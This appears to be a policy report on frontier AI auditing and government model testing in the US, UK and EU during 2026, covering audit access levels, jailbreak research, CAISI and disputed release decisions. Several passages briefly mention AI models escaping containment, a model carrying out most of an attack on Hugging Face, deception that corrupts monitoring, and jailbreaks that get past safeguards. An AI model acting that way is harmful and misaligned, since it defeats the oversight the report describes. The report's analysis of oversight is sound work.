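| Level | Time and cost | Main access | A conclusion the auditor might reach | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, with visible reasoning and removable filters; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out; undisclosed models |
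| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, incident records, staff interviews | The company's own tests give the same results when the auditor repeats them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
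| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 only the first level was in use, and the paper listed METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest examples. According to the paper's forecast, the second level would be ready by the middle of the year, and the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. The fourth is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept a company's claims without proof.

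FAR.AI had less access than the first level provides, but its conclusion is firmer than the one in the table's first row because a working jailbreak, like a success in a capability test, is easier to interpret than a failure to find one. Deeper access is most valuable for reassuring people, since public access is often enough to show a reason for concern.

The levels also address what the paper calls an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about one system but wrong about the company. An audit of OpenAI's public models in June 2026 could have been accurate and still missed the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

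Staff of METR and Apollo Research helped write the paper, and their organisations would probably do some of the audits it recommends. The paper focuses on closed models and says that open ones pose different problems, so its levels would need some adapting for a company like DeepSeek.

### Obstacles to outside research

Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and companies may suspend accounts that appear to be making them. This can affect researchers because testing a jailbreak looks much like using one for a crime. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that fear of losing an account or facing a lawsuit discourages honest safety research. That fear may also distort the public record, since a strict company could end up with fewer published failures than a tolerant one whose models are equally vulnerable. Open models get so much scrutiny partly because no company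 can ban researchers from a model running on their own computers.

Hosted products also change without notice. A developer may replace the model, adjust a filter or send requests to a different model. If a second team can't reproduce a jailbreak, the first team may have made a mistake or the product may have changed between the two tests. People who tried GPT-5 on its launch day, for example, didn't know that the router that picks a model for each request was broken, so their results may not match later ones.

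Realistic tests can cost too much for a small group. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said he wanted to test whether models could exploit serious unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, his team would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten tasks could cost as much as $1 million before anyone ran a model. A leading AI company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, but the escapes that summer were a good reason not to allow that.

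Researchers with privileged access face other limits. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release and cut down its assessment to fit, but it got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says at least 20 are often necessary. NPR could report the shortfall because SecureBio had filled in the standard's disclosure form. Most contracts between developers and evaluators remain confidential, and developers can influence when a study happens, what it covers, and what the evaluators publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power."

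Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.

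Access may get harder as models become more valuable to thieves. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned in 2025 that stricter security would add to the limits evaluators already faced. One possible answer is software that lets an evaluator run private questions on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. CAISI has an agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined to study such methods, according to NIST's *Announcement*. OpenMined had already tried its software with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

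### Legal protection for researchers

Software security went through a similar dispute earlier. Many companies now publish rules allowing outsiders to probe their products, and some pay for reported flaws. In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on doing the same for AI. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers wanted "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protection for people who test models in good faith.

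In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* set out a more detailed version of the idea, which would protect researchers from account bans as well as lawsuits, provided they disclosed their findings responsibly and didn't misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the researcher would have to show that they had met these conditions, so a criminal could not escape punishment just by claiming to be a researcher. The paper also warned against protecting auditors so broadly that nobody would be liable if an audited system caused harm.

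Since then lawmakers have done more for professional auditors than for independent researchers. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, also relies on independent verification organisations. As CNBC describes them, these measures give approved auditors an official role, but they would not stop a developer from banning an independent researcher's account.

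Most outside researchers still depend on companies' voluntary promises for protection. Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets participants publish, but it covers only hacking.

### Many testers or deep access

Official testers have advantages that outsiders can't match. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that by May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. This access gives a government early warning of what models can do. But the public has seen only a handful of the results, so outsiders can't correct mistakes in the rest.

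With public access, more people look for problems, and a developer can't veto what they publish. A government may learn more about questions such as whether a product's safeguards work from ten small groups who publish their methods than from one confidential study. But public testers can't examine a model before its release, and this matters more as companies use their strongest models internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that release to the public "is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want to begin testing during training.

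The main argument against wide access is that it equips people who want to do harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate on biology tasks than novices with only the internet. Almost 90% of those with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information, despite the safeguards. Public versions therefore already give unskilled people considerable help with these tasks, and a version without safeguards would presumably give more. The tasks were done on a computer, so the study doesn't show that the novices could have carried out the work in a laboratory.

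The argument is strong against releasing the weights of a dangerous model or giving everyone a version that never refuses, but weaker against letting researchers test products that criminals can already buy. Publication is a harder case, because a working jailbreak is useful to both researchers and criminals. FAR.AI reused one that had been available to anyone on social media. UK AISI summarises a Canadian proposal under which evaluators would explain their purpose and method but withhold dangerous test questions and details of jailbreaks. Readers would learn that a safeguard failed without learning how to break it, but they could not check the result themselves.

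As a compromise, developers could give vetted researchers deeper access and everyone else the ordinary product. Anthropic did something similar for defenders with Mythos Preview, but it chose most of the recipients itself. A developer that picks its own critics may leave out the harshest ones, so UK AISI or CAISI could do the vetting instead.

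## Whether test results reach the decision: the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Vetting outside researchers would be new work for CAISI. Its main job is to test models and tell the rest of the government what it finds, and in early May 2026 it looked well placed to do so. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration, and on 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Experts from other agencies could join these evaluations and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

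The announcement was online only briefly before White House officials told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal story.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but dropped it a few hours before. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks had raised concerns. Trump said he did not want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An earlier draft reportedly gave officials 90 days to review a model, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The version Trump signed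 on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is public, the White House told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

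The order allows up to 30 days for the review, so a two-day review would also comply. Even 30 days is only about 21 working days, roughly what the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most outside tests. The review comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public launch may be later still.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could talk an amateur through growing a virus would not be a covered model, although CAISI's mandate includes biological and chemical weapons. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it contains no provision for a model that does badly in its review.

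The order does not mention CAISI, though it requires the lead agencies to consult CAISI's parent body, NIST, among others. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to release directives and guidance that would, among other things, help federal agencies, community banks and rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Federal Reserve was still waiting for Claude Mythos Preview on 15 July, about two weeks after that deadline.

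### CAISI's publication halt

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Journal reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. The Journal did not name its sources, but the White House did not deny the story in its statement to the paper.

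CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April, the White House asked the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, to resign after four days in the job, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST director Arvind Raman then took over as acting head, according to Ro Khanna's August letter, which Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published.

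Despite the halt, CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July. It assessed GLM-5.2 alone and Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI, publishing the latter assessment on 23 July. It seems to have published no assessment of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the two American models over which the government intervened that summer.

Politics may explain part of this, but there are more ordinary reasons. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and publish what they find, whereas American developers give CAISI unreleased models in confidence. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had also told CAISI to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Yet Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing these results, which a simple wish to embarrass China would not explain.

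The public record now covers Chinese models more fully than American ones. American models appear in CAISI's reports on Chinese models only for comparison, with their safeguards off. The reports show that the best American models are better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not whether CAISI found a way around the American models' safeguards.

Suppose CAISI tested the safeguards of ten Chinese and ten American models and found a serious weakness in four of each. If it published only the Chinese results, the public would know of four Chinese models with weak safeguards and no American ones, although every published result was correct.

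### Who decided on Fable 5

The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that CAISI's tests nevertheless seem to have had little influence on the order. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president. It names Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

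CAISI did have evidence to offer. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's technical abilities, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. But Politico lists seven officials in the first discussions, none of them from CAISI, and Transformer repeats that list. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, three days after the shutdown.

This is good evidence of who was in the discussions, but weaker evidence of what they had read. The export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, pointed to CAISI when Congress asked him who had done the analysis. Lutnick may have received CAISI's results on paper, or he may have received them and favored the NSA's view.

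CAISI's work may have mattered more when the controls ended. It tested the improved safeguards during the shutdown, and Lutnick cited an evaluation by his department when he lifted the restrictions. But Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles were also pressing the Commerce Department to restore access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for demands closer to what Sacks wanted. The favourable test result and the pressure from Bessent and Wiles both supported lifting the restrictions, so the outcome doesn't show which of them influenced the decision.

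### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes the company describing this as a "short-term step". OpenAI also said that this level of government oversight should not become permanent.

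It is unclear how much control officials had over the list of customers. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared its partners' details with the government. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

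The request reportedly followed concerns at Cairncross's office and at the White House science and technology office. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, adds that officials wanted intelligence agencies to find the threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. Neither office has published a test result to support the request. According to Transformer, CAISI played a peripheral part in the delay and the later approval.

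Officials also had no agreed threshold for the model, because the framework that the June order called for was still five weeks from completion. METR published its evaluation on the day of the announcement and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. The government could have responded to this evidence in public but did not. The evaluation does not settle whether the delay was sensible, since officials were worried about hacking.

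De Mooy (2026), a policy consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the limits lasted two weeks. De Mooy doubts that the process was really voluntary and suspects that the companies complied because resisting would have hurt them more. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that did not comply. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic did not withdraw a model when officials asked, and it received an export-control letter the same day.

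### What is known about the testing framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that the three companies had still not seen the details of the final version on the morning of the meeting.

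The White House then did not release the document. Some of what it covers is known from the June order, leaks and people campaigning for its release. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the document applies to models that developers do not release openly. Politico's sources, cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, said it would cover only top-tier American products.

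| Question | What is known | What remains secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests? | The NSA director decides which models are covered; CAISI will reportedly have a "crucial" role | Which agency runs each test, and who the evaluators are |
| Which models? | Closed models, reportedly only the strongest American ones | The score that makes a model "covered", and which models have reached it |
| For how long? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | How long each review has taken |
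| Against what standard? | A classified benchmark of hacking ability | The tasks, the scoring, the token budget, and whether safeguards are on or off |
| What follows a bad result? | The order sets no consequence and creates no licence | Whether officials would ask for repairs, a delay or limits on customers |
| Who gets early access? | Partners whom the developer and the government choose together | Their names, and how officials select them |

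If the framework covers only closed American models, it leaves out the open Chinese models that worried Congress that summer. A voluntary review of those models before release would be hard to arrange anyway, because CAISI can usually test them only once their weights are public.

Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive". This is a company's claim about a government test, as is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view of Fable 5. CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results, or even say whether a company took part.

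On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments, Cairncross's office and the White House science and technology office to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Protect Democracy wanted the unclassified records by 30 September, including the names of the participants and the terms on which they took part.

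By the middle of the month the government had handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, who received a copy, found nearly all the useful text blacked out. He could learn little more than that Michael Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

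### Secrecy or publication

The government's case for secrecy is partly that publishing a hacking benchmark could reveal methods of attack and let developers train their models on its tasks. Semafor's writer adds that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start in both attack and defence, which loses its value if everybody has it. He also thinks there is not yet much to hide, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

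Officials also need to keep the trust of developers, who voluntarily give them unreleased models, often with the safeguards removed. The order promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to sell shares. A bad government report during a share sale could be very expensive for a company, and a company that feared one could stop volunteering its models.

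UK AISI's experience counts against that worry. It published its results for Mythos Preview within about a week of the model's announcement, and Anthropic still let it test Fable 5 two months later. An agency can also publish scores while keeping its test tasks private, as UK AISI does and as CAISI did with PortBench, the coding test it used on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The strongest reason to publish test results is that evaluators make mistakes. When CAISI published its nine benchmark scores for V4 Pro, outsiders could work out that three tests accounted for most of the gap with GPT-5.5. They cannot do the same for whatever evidence led officials to hold back GPT-5.6. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that publishing also helps customers, because a business that knows what the reviewers looked for can better judge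 whether a later failure came from the model or from its own installation.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Officials who can quietly decide who gets a model first can reward friends, and a company that gets a fair but unwelcome decision cannot tell that it was fair. This risk is more than theoretical, because the administration had already been in a public feud with Anthropic. There is no public evidence that anyone has abused the framework, but given the secrecy, there would probably be none even if someone had.

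Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan its next release around them, while a smaller one may have to guess whether its model will be covered.

De Mooy proposes a compromise taken from export controls. For decades the United States has published the thresholds at which controls begin, such as encryption key length or computer speed, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI models by publishing the level of hacking ability that triggers a review.

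This is a good idea, but a hacking threshold is harder to write than a key length, because a key length is in the specification and a model's measured ability depends on how someone tests it. In UK AISI's tests, a larger token budget raised one model's hacking horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. A two-hour threshold would have exempted that model when tested with the small budget and covered it when tested with the large one. The government would therefore have to publish the main test conditions along with the threshold, which it could do without revealing any of the tasks.

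### A new name and a new chain of command

In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and CAISI's new name that autumn follows his usage. In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and Wiles. The other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none of the four runs a body that mainly tests AI models.

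The accord in the headline is a voluntary agreement in which leading AI companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking in unintended ways. The administration has not explained how it will monitor these commitments.

An informal change may matter more for CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked to have CAISI's staff report to it informally. The article, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, does not identify the office. Critics told the Associated Press that findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

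The people who decided on Fable 5 were close to the president and CAISI's staff were not, so reporting directly to the White House might have helped CAISI get its results to them. But an official who dislikes a finding can suppress it more easily if the researchers report to that official's office, and outsiders are unlikely to notice if CAISI no longer publishes. Reporting to the White House would be less worrying if CAISI could publish its assessments without White House approval.

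### Britain: influence without regulatory power

UK AISI has no direct regulatory power either, so it can't order a developer to hand over a model or stop a model from going on sale. Transformer nevertheless judges that UK AISI has more influence on its own government than CAISI has in Washington, largely because of its connections. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their systems.

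UK AISI's findings also reach developers. The documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic released with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Transformer treats this as a sign that the British testers are more effective. That may be right, but CAISI may have reported weaknesses that it or the developers chose not to publish.

The British government used the results for warnings and advice to businesses, as it did after the Mythos Preview tests. It did not have to decide whether an American company could release a model, so nobody knows whether UK AISI's evidence would still influence decisions in a political fight like the one over Fable 5.

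British access also depends on the United States, since the licence requirement for Fable 5, as written, covered UK AISI's staff too. If the US government restricted another American model in the same way, UK AISI could lose access to it when an outside opinion would be most useful.

Funding explains some of the difference between the institutes. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, and the Associated Press reports about eight times. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counts only CAISI's regular allocation of $10 million a year. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million in 2026. Both ratios put the British budget at roughly $80–90 million.

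UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. A small expert team can test one model excellently, but it will struggle to test a dozen in a year as thoroughly as UK AISI can, and expert probing is the slowest part of the work.

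### The European Union: power that is still new

The European Commission has legal powers that the other two lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, it can require access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market.

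The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Companies can also be fined for refusing to give access, so a developer that declines a test to avoid a bad result still risks a fine.

This gives the Commission something it lacked in April, when it had only high-level briefings about Mythos Preview. The law also lists what can follow a bad result and applies the same list to every company, whereas the American framework leaves this open.

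In early December the Commission was still preparing investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it does not seem to have published an evaluation that led to a restriction. Its powers apply only if a company offers the model in Europe, and some lawyers argue that they do not cover research on unreleased models. Withdrawing an open-weight model would not remove the copies people already have.

The United States, with its voluntary scheme, has so far acted faster and more drastically than Europe. It went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day, using a law written for exports. The European procedure would probably have taken much longer, but Anthropic would have known what the Commission was accusing it of, and the Commission would have had a legal way to obtain Amazon's finding and get access to the model. Officials who expect to face real emergencies need some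 of the American speed, and they could get it from a short restriction that lapses unless testers confirm the danger.

### Bills that would change CAISI

Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies is legally required to listen to CAISI's staff. Congress has considered several ways to strengthen the centre.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in the last week of June, would write CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That is double its regular budget but only a third more than the centre had in 2026 with the loan. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a rule caps what such a bill can give an agency. The bill would also require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers.

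The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI appears to get. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats objected to the draft's limits on state AI laws, leaving it almost no chance of passing in this Congress, although its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

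Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, the Pentagon or the State Department, because safety findings can conflict with Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth. The Pentagon and the Energy Department have more experience with classified work. But the Journal's analysts expected fewer findings to be published if security agencies took more control of testing, so a move could give the findings more influence within the government even as fewer of them became public.

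Bessent has instead proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, the plan resembles one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. It could make the reviews more consistent, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for, but it would also let companies help design the reviews they undergo.

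As their supporters and critics describe them, these proposals would give CAISI more money, strengthen its legal position or move it elsewhere. None would clearly have required Lutnick to obtain CAISI's assessment before he restricted Fable 5, or to publish it afterwards. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to requiring disclosure, because it would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
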